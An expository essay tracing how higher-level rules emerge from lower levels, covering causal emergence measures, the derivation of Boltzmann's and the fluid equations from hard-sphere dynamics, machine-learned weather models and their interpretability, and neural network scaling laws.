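Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3 it moves to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and from state 4 it always stays at 4. If an experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. If we know which state the experimenter set, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for states 1 to 3 and zero for state 4, an average of 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, 0.81 bits. If states 1, 2 and 3 are merged into one group, the system always stays in the group where it starts. When the experimenter sets each group half the time, the effective information is 1 bit, so the grouped description appears to contain more information than the detailed one.

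But the two calculations describe different experiments. The experimenter chooses state 4 a quarter of the time in the first and half the time in the second. If the experimenter chooses the detailed states with the weights the grouping implies, 1/2 for state 4 and 1/6 for each of the others, the uncertainty about the next state is 1.79 bits. Of these, 0.79 remain once the current state is known, so the effective information is again exactly 1 bit. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee raised an objection of this kind in 2022. It holds in general, because if the experiment stays the same, merging states can never increase the information that one step carries about the next.

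Quanta Magazine's *The New Math of How Large-Scale Order Emerges* reports that Hoel and Renzo Comolatti had meanwhile tried twelve other measures of causal strength and found systems with causal emergence under every one. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one formula. But the objection still applies if the weights on the detailed states change whenever the description does.

In 2025 Hoel published a revised theory, *Causal Emergence 2.0*. It scores a description by how reliably each state leads to a particular next state and how specifically that next state points back to its cause, both relative to the number of states. It credits each level only with what that level adds to the more detailed ones. In the four-state example, the score equals the effective information divided by the maximum possible for that number of states, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two.

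| Description | How often each state is set | Effective information (bits) | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | 1/4 each | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Two groups | 1/2 each | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four states, weighted like the groups | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The revision answers part of the objection, since the groups now score higher even when the weights match. But the remaining gap comes entirely from the division, because both descriptions give 1 bit about the next step and the detailed one uses twice as many states. The grouping is therefore more compact, much as "glider" is a shorter description of five moving cells, but this doesn't show that the group has an effect that the four states leave out. Shalizi's notebook *Emergent Properties* defines emergence by efficiency, counting higher-level quantities as emergent if they are a function of the lower-level ones and can be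 predicted more efficiently. He reports a proof that the thermodynamics of a simple gas qualifies.

### Levels that run like software

In 2024, Fernando Rosas, Anil Seth and five colleagues proposed a less demanding test than Hoel's. The higher level must predict its own future as well as the lower level can, but it does not have to do better. They compare this to a computer, where a programmer can predict what a program will do without knowing anything about the electrons in the chip.

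Researchers have defined three kinds of closure, including informational and causal closure, which Quanta Magazine describes. The merged state B has informational closure when both return probabilities are 0.2. A level has causal closure if adjusting the details underneath would give no additional control over it. Computer scientists apply a related idea, causal abstraction, to trained neural networks.

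The third kind, computational closure, compares the smallest machines that predict each level as well as possible. The American physicist James Crutchfield developed the method for finding such a machine. Two histories count as the same state of the machine if they lead to the same probabilities for everything that may follow. A level is computationally closed if its machine is a coarse-grained version of the machine for the level below.

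In the three-state system, removing detail can make the best predictor more complicated. When the return probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, the machine for the detailed system needs only the states A, B1 and B2. The best machine for someone who sees only A and B has to count the steps since the last visit to A. The forecast changes a little with every step, so this machine needs infinitely many states and can't be made by merging A, B1 and B2.

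Rosas and colleagues tested their criteria on several model systems. In one, a walker moves at random through a city with many streets inside each neighborhood and few between them. The chance of moving to another neighborhood hardly depends on which street the walker is on, so the neighborhoods form a level of their own. They also found such levels in artificial neural networks that recognize a pattern even when individual units differ.

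Exact closure is probably rare outside models like these. Rosas told Quanta Magazine that Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a storm that has lasted for centuries, might qualify, but that nobody had done the analysis. He thinks living things are often only partly closed. Heart cells can beat together despite large differences in their chemistry, but a single wrong letter in the genetic code can be fatal. For such cases, a measure of how much lower-level details affect the higher level would be more useful than a yes or no, as the Rossby number is for Buys Ballot's rule. Chris Adami, a physicist at Michigan State University, welcomed the mathematics but objected to the idea that a higher level can drive a lower one, because the higher level "is just degrees of freedom that you've invented".

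### An algorithm that found El Niño

All these tests start from a proposed grouping, but in 2016 Krzysztof Chalupka, Tobias Bischoff, Pietro Perona and Eberhardt used a similar criterion to find a grouping in real data. They gave an algorithm maps of east-west winds and sea surface temperatures over the equatorial Pacific. Every few years the trade winds there weaken and the water in the central and eastern ocean becomes unusually warm, a pattern called El Niño. In other years the same water is unusually cold, a pattern called La Niña. They gave the algorithm no information about when either had occurred.

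It put two wind maps in the same group if they gave the same probabilities for the temperature maps. It put two temperature maps in the same group if they were about as likely as each other under any given wind map. This is close to the rule for merging B1 and B2, except that it links one set of maps to another instead of linking the present to the future. The groups of temperature maps included El Niño and La Niña. The researchers also tried grouping temperature maps by appearance, and grouping wind and temperature maps together by appearance. Neither method found El Niño, so the success came from grouping maps by the relation between wind and temperature.

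The groups do not establish that the winds cause the warming, because warm water in the east also weakens the trade winds. The researchers had only observations and could not change the wind to see what happened. They also chose the equatorial Pacific and the two quantities to measure because meteorologists already knew that something important happens there, just as Charney had taken the size of a storm from weather maps.

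## Deriving the equations of air flow from colliding molecules (1872–2025)

Charney and other forecasters treated air as a continuous fluid and took the fluid equations as their lower level. But density, wind and temperature at a point are averages over enormous numbers of molecules, so the fluid equations are also higher-level rules. In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert included their derivation in his list of unsolved problems. His sixth problem called for an axiomatic treatment of physics, and he wanted mathematicians to work out the limits that "lead from the atomistic view to the laws of motion of continua" (quoted in Gorban 2018, *Hilbert's Sixth Problem*).

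Hilbert took the idea from the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who worked at a time when, as the mathematician Sergio Simonella notes, not all scientists accepted that atoms existed. In 1872 Boltzmann had found an equation that describes a gas at a level between molecules and fluid. The problem therefore has two steps. The first is to derive Boltzmann's equation from Newton's laws for the molecules, and the second is to derive the fluid equations from Boltzmann's equation.

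### What each description leaves out

Boltzmann replaced the full list of molecular positions and velocities with one function, f(x, v), the density of molecules near position x that have a velocity near v. The function doesn't record which molecule is which, or whether one molecule's velocity is related to another's. The fluid description keeps only five numbers at each point: the density, the temperature and the three components of the average velocity (the wind). It leaves out the full distribution of molecular velocities around that average.

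Boltzmann's equation gives the rate at which f changes as molecules drift and collide. Collisions remove molecules from velocity v and bring others to it. For molecules that behave like hard balls, the net gain is a sum, over every possible partner velocity v₁ and angle of impact, of

f(v′) f(v₁′) − f(v) f(v₁),

weighted by how fast the two balls approach each other. The velocities v′ and v₁′ are those that a collision would turn into v and v₁.

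The products in this formula assume that the two balls are independent. If a tenth of the balls near some point are fast, the formula assumes that both balls are fast in a hundredth of the pairs there. Without independence, a physicist would need a separate function for pairs. The equation for pairs involves triples, the equation for triples involves groups of four, and so on. The averages of gusts in weather models lead to the same kind of chain. Prandtl ended that chain with a formula he could not derive. Boltzmann ended his by assuming independence, and the first step of Hilbert's problem is to prove that Newton's laws justify this assumption.

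### Loschmidt's objection

Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time, so a film of two balls colliding still shows a possible collision when played backward. Boltzmann's equation has a direction, because it implies that a quantity called entropy never decreases. Under his equation, gas released in the corner of an isolated box spreads out and never gathers there again. In 1876 Josef Loschmidt, Boltzmann's colleague in Vienna, pointed out that if every molecule's velocity were reversed, Newton's laws would take the gas straight back to the corner. An equation that forbids this return therefore can't be derived from those laws alone.

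Collisions create dependence between the balls' velocities. Two balls from different parts of the gas usually have unrelated velocities when they meet. After they collide, their velocities are related, because they have exchanged momentum and are moving away from the same place. Boltzmann's formula needs independence only for balls that are about to collide. If all velocities are reversed, the balls about to collide are the ones that have just collided, so the formula counts them wrongly.

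So this derivation, like that of the gas law, needs a premise about the state of the molecules, in this case at the start. This premise also supplies the direction of time. If someone assumed that the balls were independent at noon and calculated backward, the same reasoning would show entropy rising toward the past.

### Lanford's theorem

In 1975 the American mathematician Oscar Lanford proved that Boltzmann's equation follows from Newton's laws for a gas of hard balls that start out independent. He made the balls smaller and more numerous while keeping their number times the square of their diameter fixed, so halving the diameter means having four times as many balls. Each ball still travels about as far between collisions, but the balls fill half as much space. In the limit they fill no space, and Boltzmann's equation becomes exact.

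Lanford's theorem covers only "a fraction of the collision time" (Gorban and Karlin, 2013, *Hilbert's 6th Problem*). A molecule in air at sea level travels about 68 nanometers between collisions at about 470 m/s, so it collides about every 0.14 nanoseconds. Air behaves like a fluid because its molecules collide repeatedly, but the theorem covers a period too short for most of them to collide even once.

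The proof adds up the effects of all possible histories with one collision, two collisions, three and so on. The available estimate for histories with n collisions scales like (Ct)ⁿ, where t is time and C is a constant. These estimates add up to a finite total if Ct is one-half, but not once Ct reaches 1. There is also a physical obstacle, because repeated collisions build up correlations that destroy the independence on which Lanford's result relies, according to a tribute to the mathematician Yu Deng published by MFO, the mathematical research institute at Oberwolfach in Germany.

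Other mathematicians proved versions that hold for longer times, but only for a gas so thin that its molecules hardly ever collide, or for one at or very close to equilibrium, and neither case includes ordinary wind.

### Following the collisions back

Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long Time Derivation of the Boltzmann Equation from Hard Sphere Dynamics*, removed the time limit. They proved that if Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution up to some time, however late, the solution correctly describes the balls for that whole period, provided they are small enough and start out independent. The balls in any small group also stay nearly independent of one another, except that they cannot overlap. The gas may start far from equilibrium, but very fast balls must be rare.

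The MFO tribute calls this "essentially optimal" because the result holds for as long as the solution to Boltzmann's equation stays smooth. That condition restricts the result, since mathematicians have not proved that smooth solutions for a general gas exist beyond a limited time, except in special circumstances such as near equilibrium.

Deng and colleagues began by dividing the long time into short intervals. Deng had the idea in a fried-chicken stall, according to the HLF Foundation's *How a Fried-Chicken Question Helped a Mathematician Cut Through Time*, and he and Hani first made it work for interacting waves. Within each interval, the sum for Boltzmann's equation is finite. But the balls are exactly independent only at the start of the first interval, because they carry correlations from earlier collisions into every later one.

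Loschmidt's argument shows that a proof that these correlations are still small at the end of an interval must use more than their size at the start. Reversing every velocity at the end of the first interval leaves the size of the correlations unchanged. A proof that used only their size would therefore also apply to the reversed gas, and would imply that it goes on spreading out as Boltzmann's equation predicts. But Newton's laws take the reversed gas back to where it started.

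A proof therefore has to keep information about where the correlations came from. Deng and colleagues traced them back through every earlier interval to the collisions that produced them. They did not need to trace the independent part back, because they had already shown that it was close to the solution of Boltzmann's equation and could use that solution at the start of each interval. Since they traced only small terms all the way back, they avoided the sum that had stopped Lanford.

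They drew each history as a diagram, with a point for every collision and lines for the paths between collisions. A loop appears when balls linked by earlier collisions meet again, for example when A hits B, B hits C, and C hits A. Such a meeting is unlikely because, seen from a distance of 1, a ball of diameter ε covers only about ε² of the possible directions. Each extra loop multiplies the number of possible diagrams by at most a power of the logarithm of 1/ε, but it also multiplies the probability of each diagram by a power of ε. As the balls shrink, the drop in probability outweighs the growth in the number of diagrams. Most of the nearly 200-page paper proves the estimate of this drop, using a procedure that cuts any diagram into pieces with one or two collisions each, whose probabilities can be calculated directly.

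### From Boltzmann's equation to a fluid

Mathematicians already understood the second step much better. Collisions do not change the total number of balls, their total momentum or their total energy. Adding up Boltzmann's equation over all velocities therefore removes the collision terms and leaves equations for density, wind and temperature. These equations still contain the flow of momentum and heat, which depends on the full function f. But frequent collisions push f toward a bell-shaped curve,

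f = ρ/(2πT)^(3/2) × e^(−|v − u|²/2T),

where ρ is the density, u is the wind, T is the temperature, and the units make the mass of a ball and the constant k equal to 1. The five fluid numbers now determine f, so they also determine the flows, and the fluid description is closed. The pressure comes out as ρT, which is the gas law in these units. The derivation that Nagel used had to assume that molecules favor no direction, but here collisions bring that about, once the wind is subtracted.

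Small departures from the curve produce viscosity, the friction between layers of fluid that move at different speeds. In 1860 the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell deduced that the viscosity of a gas should not depend on its density. A denser gas has more molecules to carry momentum between the layers, but each molecule travels a shorter distance before it collides. The result surprised Maxwell, and he later confirmed it by experiment. Prandtl based his formula for gusts on the same picture, but gusts lack the frequent collisions that justify it for molecules.

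Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) joined the two steps in *Hilbert's Sixth Problem*. They extended their theorem to a box in which a ball that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite one. They let the balls shrink, and then let the collision rate grow without limit. This gave the Euler equations, which describe a compressible fluid without viscosity, and the Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations, which include viscosity and heat conduction. The Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations apply here to slow flow in a nearly uniform gas.

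Some specialists had doubted that the second step would work so well. Gorban and Karlin described the slow-flow limit as "almost no flow at all" and thought that in other cases Boltzmann's equation might lead to equations quite different from the classical ones. In 2018 Gorban still called the step unsolved. These doubts mostly concern gases whose properties change noticeably over the distance a molecule travels between collisions, as they do inside a shock wave. The 2025 theorem covers the limit in which that distance becomes negligible, so it can be correct even if the doubts are justified.

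### Checks and criticisms

The 2024 paper appeared as a preprint and was revised in July 2025. In January 2026, four mathematicians who had worked on related problems presented the proof at the Bourbaki seminar in Paris, where specialists explain important new results to other mathematicians. Their written account, *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (2026), calls the 2024 paper a "crucial advance" and refers to the 2025 paper as a preprint. Deng received the Fields Medal that summer, partly for this work, according to University of Chicago News' *UChicago Prof. Yu Deng receives Fields Medal, highest honor in mathematics*. A proof this long could still contain errors, but people well placed to find a serious one have studied the argument and accept it. *On particles and waves* (2026), another appraisal, says that the problem has been solved for a rarefied gas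 of hard balls.

In *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025), the philosopher of physics Shan Gao accepts the mathematics but denies that it solves Hilbert's problem. He objects that the balls fill a vanishing share of the space. Raising the collision rate afterward does not make the gas denser, so in his view the result describes a rescaled gas and not a real fluid. He also argues that in a dense fluid the same molecules collide with one another repeatedly, so the independence assumption behind Boltzmann's equation fails.

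Both points are correct for liquids. In water, the molecules fill more than a third of the space and attract one another strongly, and nobody has derived its flow from Newton's laws in this way. But Gao overstates his case when he calls the derivation circular, because Deng and colleagues assume independence only at the start and prove that it continues to hold approximately. His objection about density also matters much less for air, whose molecules fill about 0.07 percent of the space at sea level.

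### How close the theorem comes to real air

A gas behaves like a fluid when its Knudsen number, the distance a molecule travels between collisions divided by the distance over which the flow changes, is small. Near the ground, a molecule travels about 68 nanometers between collisions, so the Knudsen number is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ for a weather feature 1 km across and below one in ten thousand even for the smallest eddies, which are about a millimeter across. But at an altitude of 120 km, a molecule travels about 3 meters between collisions, so engineers cannot treat the air around a returning spacecraft there as an ordinary fluid.

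A small Knudsen number is good evidence that the fluid equations suit the weather, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of their error. In three dimensions, the 2024 paper limits the error in f to ε^θ, with θ equal to 1/354,294. If the balls are a ten-billionth as wide as the region they move in, the limit is about 0.9999, almost as large as the total of f, which is 1. Deng and colleagues chose θ for convenience and expect that a more refined proof could bring it close to 1, which would reduce the limit to roughly one part in ten billion.

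The collision rate is a harder problem. In the 2024 proof, it can grow only as a power of log|log ε|, which rises from 3.1 to 5.4 when ε falls from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But a kilometer of air is about 15 billion times as long as a molecule's path between collisions. Forecasters can use the Rossby number to estimate how wrong the wind rule will be in a given storm, but they cannot yet use this theorem to estimate the error in the fluid equations.

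Air also differs from a gas of hard balls because nitrogen and oxygen molecules are pairs of atoms that can spin, so part of the energy from compression goes into rotation. Slowly halving the volume of insulated air at 20 °C warms it to about 113 °C, whereas a gas of smooth hard balls, which cannot take up energy by spinning, would reach about 192 °C. The fluid equations have the same form for both gases, but they contain a number that differs between them, and the theorem would give the wrong value for air.

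Mathematicians have started to replace the hard balls with more realistic particles. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (2026) extends the approach to particles that push on one another over a short distance, though still in an increasingly dilute gas. This is harder because several particles can interact at once. In *Rigorous derivation of a binary-ternary Boltzmann equation*, Ampatzoglou and Pavlović (2025) derived an equation for a gas in which particles can interact in threes as well as in pairs.

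Even in a gas that met every condition, the theorem would describe only average behavior. Chance makes the number of molecules in a cubic millimeter of air vary by around six parts in a billion. The Bourbaki account lists the behavior of such fluctuations over long times among the open questions. The fluctuations are far too small to affect Buys Ballot's rule, but if Lorenz was right that errors spread from small eddies to large ones, they could eventually change a particular storm's path.

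The theorem is further from describing water vapor. Vapor molecules condense into cloud droplets because they attract one another, and the heat they release helps drive thunderstorms. The theorem's hard balls do not attract one another, so a gas of them can have winds and sound waves but cannot form clouds.

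## Weather models learned from data (2022–2026)

Since 2022, some of the most accurate weather forecasts have come from neural networks built without the fluid equations. Designers usually train them on about 40 years of ERA5, a set of global maps of past weather that ECMWF reconstructed by fitting a physics-based model to historical observations. For Huawei's Pangu-Weather, each map contains about 72 million numbers, which give the temperature, humidity, wind and height of 13 pressure levels at points a quarter of a degree apart, plus four quantities at the surface.

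From a map x(t), the network N calculates the next one:

x(t + Δt) = N(x(t)).

The step Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours. Training reduces the average difference between the network's output and the ERA5 map for the later time. To forecast ten days ahead in 24-hour steps, a forecaster runs the network ten times, using each output as the next input. This takes minutes on a single graphics chip.

Meteorologists had good reasons to doubt that a model could learn to forecast the weather from data alone. One way to forecast from past records is to find a day that looks like today and see what happened next, but in 1994 Huug van den Dool estimated that finding a close enough match would take about 10³⁰ years of records. A neural network doesn't need a matching day, because training fits one smooth rule to all the days at once.

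The fluid equations still contribute indirectly. ECMWF used them to make ERA5, and most learned models start each forecast from a map that a physics-based system prepared. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) therefore concludes that AI "shifts, rather than removes" the need for physics-based modeling.

### Accuracy compared with physics-based models

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared forecasts of 2022 land temperatures from two learned Google models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Their main score is the average distance between an ensemble's temperatures and the actual one, minus half the average distance between the ensemble's own temperatures. Lower is better, and an ensemble scores badly if it is far off or too confident. Three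 days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 25 percent lower than ECMWF's, and GenCast's was 17 percent lower. A standard statistical correction lowered ECMWF's own score by 14 percent, so much of the gap came from errors that forecasters already know how to reduce.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) warns that learned models have an unfair advantage when they are tested with the same scoring formula they were trained on. Google trained WeatherNext 2, but not GenCast, on the formula that Wessel and colleagues used, so GenCast's 17 percent is the more reliable figure.

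Record-breaking weather should be harder for a network to forecast, because its training data contain nothing as extreme. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that physics-based models forecast records better. Wessel and colleagues reply that the networks in that test each gave a single forecast, and that training had pushed them toward the average of the possible outcomes. If 34 °C and 40 °C are equally likely, such a network forecasts 37 °C, which is too low if the temperature reaches 40 °C. Ensembles avoid this problem. In 2022, 39 to 45 percent of record temperatures were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2. The statistical correction brought ECMWF's figure down to about the same level. *Beyond the record* (2026) found that learned ensembles also did better for most other weather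 variables, even beyond local records.

### Predicting the past

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this accuracy by training networks to calculate the previous day's map from the current one. They counted a prediction as useful while its departures from normal in 500 hPa height had a correlation above 0.6 with the real departures. Their forecasts stayed useful for 9.1 days and their backward predictions, or "backcasts", for 6.5 days.

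A physics-based model can't run backward in time, because friction and mixing erase differences as time runs forward, and a backward calculation has to magnify those differences along with every error. Even in Lorenz's three equations of 1963, a small error grows by a factor of e in about 1.1 time units forward but in about 0.07 backward. In air, the smallest motions die out fastest, so they would grow fastest in a backward calculation.

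The networks also lacked the butterfly effect in Lorenz's 1969 sense, as Tobias Selz and George Craig had found for Pangu-Weather in 2023. Very small differences between two starting states grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two in a physics-based model, but in the networks they grew at the same steady rate as larger differences. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reproduced both results with networks trained on output from a simplified climate model, which rules out a peculiarity of ERA5 as the cause.

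### Training on fewer scales

To find the cause, they turned to another of Lorenz's systems, from 1996. It has eight slow variables, X, arranged in a ring like large weather systems around a circle of latitude. Each X is linked to 32 small, fast variables, Y:

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (sum of the 32 Y's)
dYᵢⱼ/dt = −100 Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₁(Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₂ − Yᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) − 10Yᵢⱼ + Xᵢ

The sum in the top line is the effect of the small scales on the large ones. A weather model would have to parameterize this effect.

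Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained twelve networks, half of them to run backward in time. Some were trained on only the X's and others on all the variables, with states 1, 5 or 10 computer time steps apart. The networks trained on the coarsest data behaved like the learned weather models, with good forecasts, usable backcasts and no butterfly effect. In the networks trained on complete data, backcasts blew up and small errors grew explosively, as they should, but forecasts of the X's were about seven times worse.

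The rates of error growth suggest why. If one time unit stands for five days, as is usual for this system, a tiny error grows by a factor of e in about 5.5 hours under the true equations and in about 43 hours in the network trained on the coarsest data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of the small scales on the large ones, but not the fast error growth that comes with them. In effect, it has found its own parameterization. The same idea explains the backcasts, because friction gives air flow a direction in time and acts most strongly on the small, fast motions that the coarse data leave out.

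Some of the sevenfold difference may come from how hard the task was to learn, although the researchers searched widely for good training settings. Leaving out data only removes information, so a perfect network with all the scales could not forecast worse than one with fewer. The networks with complete data had to predict 264 numbers instead of eight, with hidden layers of the same size. After one short step, their error in the X's was already 0.038, close to the 0.048 that the coarsest network reached after a step ten times as long.

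They also tested Pangu-Weather, for which Huawei had trained separate networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step fell from 24 hours to 1, the useful range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0, and small errors grew much faster. This agrees with the other experiment, but forecasting each day takes 24 runs of the one-hour network, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the one-hour network has the real butterfly effect. ERA5 comes from a model with a grid of about 31 km, so the data lack small scales whatever the time step. The one-hour network can also become unstable near the poles, and it produces more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains. Rounding errors in graphics chips can also look like the butterfly effect, so the researchers had to control the precision of every calculation.

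Charney's filter also improved forecasts by removing fast motions, but the gravity waves it removed usually have little effect on the next day's weather map. Small-scale motions such as thunderstorms affect it a good deal, so the network has to include their average effect even though it never represents them.

### Physical relations the models miss

Massimo Bonavita of ECMWF reported in 2024 that learned models did not keep wind and pressure fully in geostrophic balance, the relation behind Buys Ballot's rule. Even so, they can apparently predict the positions of highs and lows well.

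Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested how energy moves between scales. Large-scale air flow is nearly two-dimensional, so energy passes on balance from smaller eddies to larger ones. They ran four learned ensembles for five days and compared the energy at each scale with its starting value. The small scales lost energy in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, as expected, but gained energy in GenCast and ECMWF's learned model, and showed no clear change in Nvidia's FourCastNet 3. These three learned models all had realistic amounts of energy at each scale, so checking only those amounts would have missed the fault.

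The fourth model, Google's NeuralGCM, came closest. It solves the fluid equations for the large-scale flow and uses a network only for smaller processes, although it had too little energy at wavelengths below about 600 km. Chen and colleagues used a single starting date, 26 June 2021, and compared the results with another model rather than with measurements of energy transfer.

Learned models also forecast unprecedented storms poorly. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or higher from a network's training data. The network still forecast ordinary weather well, but it could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network kept some skill there, so it could apply examples from other basins.

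Other evidence suggests that some networks do learn how weather variables depend on one another. In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026), researchers gave four learned models the correct values of one variable, such as temperature, partway through a long forecast. Two of the models then adjusted their other variables sensibly, even in the tropics, where meteorologists had long assumed that this kind of correction mostly fails.

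### A cyclone feature in GraphCast

Researchers have also studied how these networks represent the atmosphere internally. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, has 36.7 million weights. It represents the atmosphere at 40,962 points around the globe, with 512 numbers at each point, and updates these numbers in 16 layers. Single numbers rarely correspond to anything recognizable. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of 512 numbers as a combination of at most 32 features from a catalog of 4,096.

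One feature, number 3243, was active mostly in tropical cyclones. The F1 score measures this match by combining the share of active points that lie in cyclones with the share of cyclone points where the feature is active. A perfect match scores 1. Feature 3243 scored 0.48, and the best of GraphCast's 512 original numbers scored 0.01. Other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs, but this was only a correlation.

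To test whether the cyclone feature affects forecasts, MacMillan and Ouellette changed its strength at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck Louisiana in August 2021. Turning it up made the storm stronger and turning it down made it weaker, while the storm kept roughly the same path. At all but the extreme settings, the wind still matched the pressure through

g dZ/dr = v²/r + fv,

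where g is gravity, Z is the height of a pressure level, r is the distance from the eye and v is the wind speed around it. This is geostrophic balance with a term added for the curved path. The largest increase, 50 percent, produced a runaway storm. The balance is good evidence that the feature affects the storm as a whole and not just the wind speed, but GraphCast's later layers may also have repaired an unbalanced change.

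### Doubts about the features

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, questioned whether such features can serve as "stable scientific variables". They examined features that stayed at the same points on GraphCast's grid when the researchers shifted all the weather east or west. Removing one of these raised the error in two-day forecasts of the 500 hPa level's height by 19 percent, while removing a feature tied to land that covered a similar area made almost no difference. So a feature can be important to the forecast without representing anything in the atmosphere.

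Gu and Last also tried to correct GraphCast's tendency to make rapidly strengthening cyclones too weak. For seven storms, turning up a feature associated with rising air reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51 percent, but they had picked the best setting for each storm after seeing the result. When they chose each storm's setting using the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the unaltered forecast's 6.4 hPa. A feature associated with spinning air cut the median error from 6.5 to 2.5 hPa, but simply adding the average error of the other six storms to the forecast gave 2.3 hPa. All these errors were measured against ERA5, whose central pressures for these storms are more than 40 hPa too high, so the corrected storms were still much weaker than the real ones.

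### Prediction without a readable rule

A forecast from GraphCast does not explain the weather the way scale analysis explains Buys Ballot's rule. GraphCast also has no counterpart to the Rossby number, so forecasters learn where it fails mainly by testing it.

Nobody can follow every step of a physics-based model either, but meteorologists know its assumptions and can change them one at a time, for example by doubling the Earth's rate of rotation to see what happens to storms. Every map in ERA5 comes from a planet that turns once a day, so there is little reason to trust what a network trained on those maps predicts for a faster rotation. Lucas had a similar objection to using economic equations fitted under one policy to predict the effects of another. This limitation matters in practice for climate projections, because no past map shows the weather of a much warmer world.

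Learned models have still shown that coarse maps taken a day apart contain enough information to forecast large-scale weather for about nine days, so the maps come close to a closed description over that period. Meteorologists had not derived this from the fluid equations, and a full explanation of the weather would have to account for it.

MacMillan and Ouellette hope researchers will eventually discover new physical processes by studying how a network's features interact. So far, people have identified features by matching them to things meteorologists already knew, such as hurricanes and sea ice. A feature that represented an unknown process would have no such match, but the grid-bound feature whose removal raised GraphCast's error by 19 percent has no match either.

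## Regularities in the training and performance of large neural networks (2020–2026)

Researchers can read every number in GraphCast, including those behind the feature that matches nothing in the atmosphere. They can do the same for any language model whose weights they have. They also know the rule that changes the weights during training, because people wrote it. In its simplest form, gradient descent, each step is

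new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss).

The slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, and η is the learning rate, a small number that the engineer chooses. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that every part of this process can be observed, and see its complexity as the obstacle to a theory. Network researchers found their main higher-level rules by measurement, as Buys Ballot and Okun did, rather than deriving them from the lower level. They did so even though they don't face the same obstacles as meteorologists, who cannot observe every gust, or economists, who have no reliable law for a household.

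Training can amplify tiny differences, so full access to a network's weights helps less than it seems to. In 2021 Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen reported that changing one weight by 10⁻¹⁰ before training could alter the finished network as much as starting again with new random weights. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, compares this to Lorenz's butterfly effect and argues that nobody can derive a language model's abilities from its units. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. This sensitivity stops people from predicting particular weights, but networks trained from different random starts usually end with nearly the same loss, much as weather forecasts that disagree about storms can agree about averages.

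### Scaling laws

Kaplan's rule of 2020, a 16 percent lower test loss for every tenfold increase in weights, cannot hold forever. It would take the loss to zero, and nobody can predict every next word of a text with certainty. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula with a floor, which is still the standard form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the test loss, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text. Hoffmann's group trained more than 400 networks, the largest with about 16 billion weights. The best fit was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

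DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a network with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. Training a network a quarter of that size on almost five times as much text takes roughly the same amount of computing, and the formula lets us compare the two networks.

| Network | Weights | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
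| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

According to the formula, Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. DeepMind trained the smaller network, Chinchilla, which predicted text better than Gopher and beat it on most other tests. The formula therefore worked for a network more than four times larger than any used to fit it.

Later versions adjust the formula for new circumstances. One, described in *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), is for developers who run short of new text and repeat what they have. It replaces D with an effective amount of text that levels off as repetitions increase. The exponents are also uncertain. When another group reconstructed Hoffmann's data and refitted the formula, β came out at 0.37 instead of 0.28. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the standard formula often fits much worse than other methods and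 has little theory behind it.

### Two derivations that disagree

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to derive an exponent from the text rather than the network's weights. It uses two measurable properties of language. Nearby tokens are strongly correlated, and the correlation weakens roughly as n^(−b), where n is the distance between them. Uncertainty about the next token also falls as more of the preceding text is known, and the gap between that uncertainty and its minimum shrinks as n^(−g), where n is now the number of preceding tokens.

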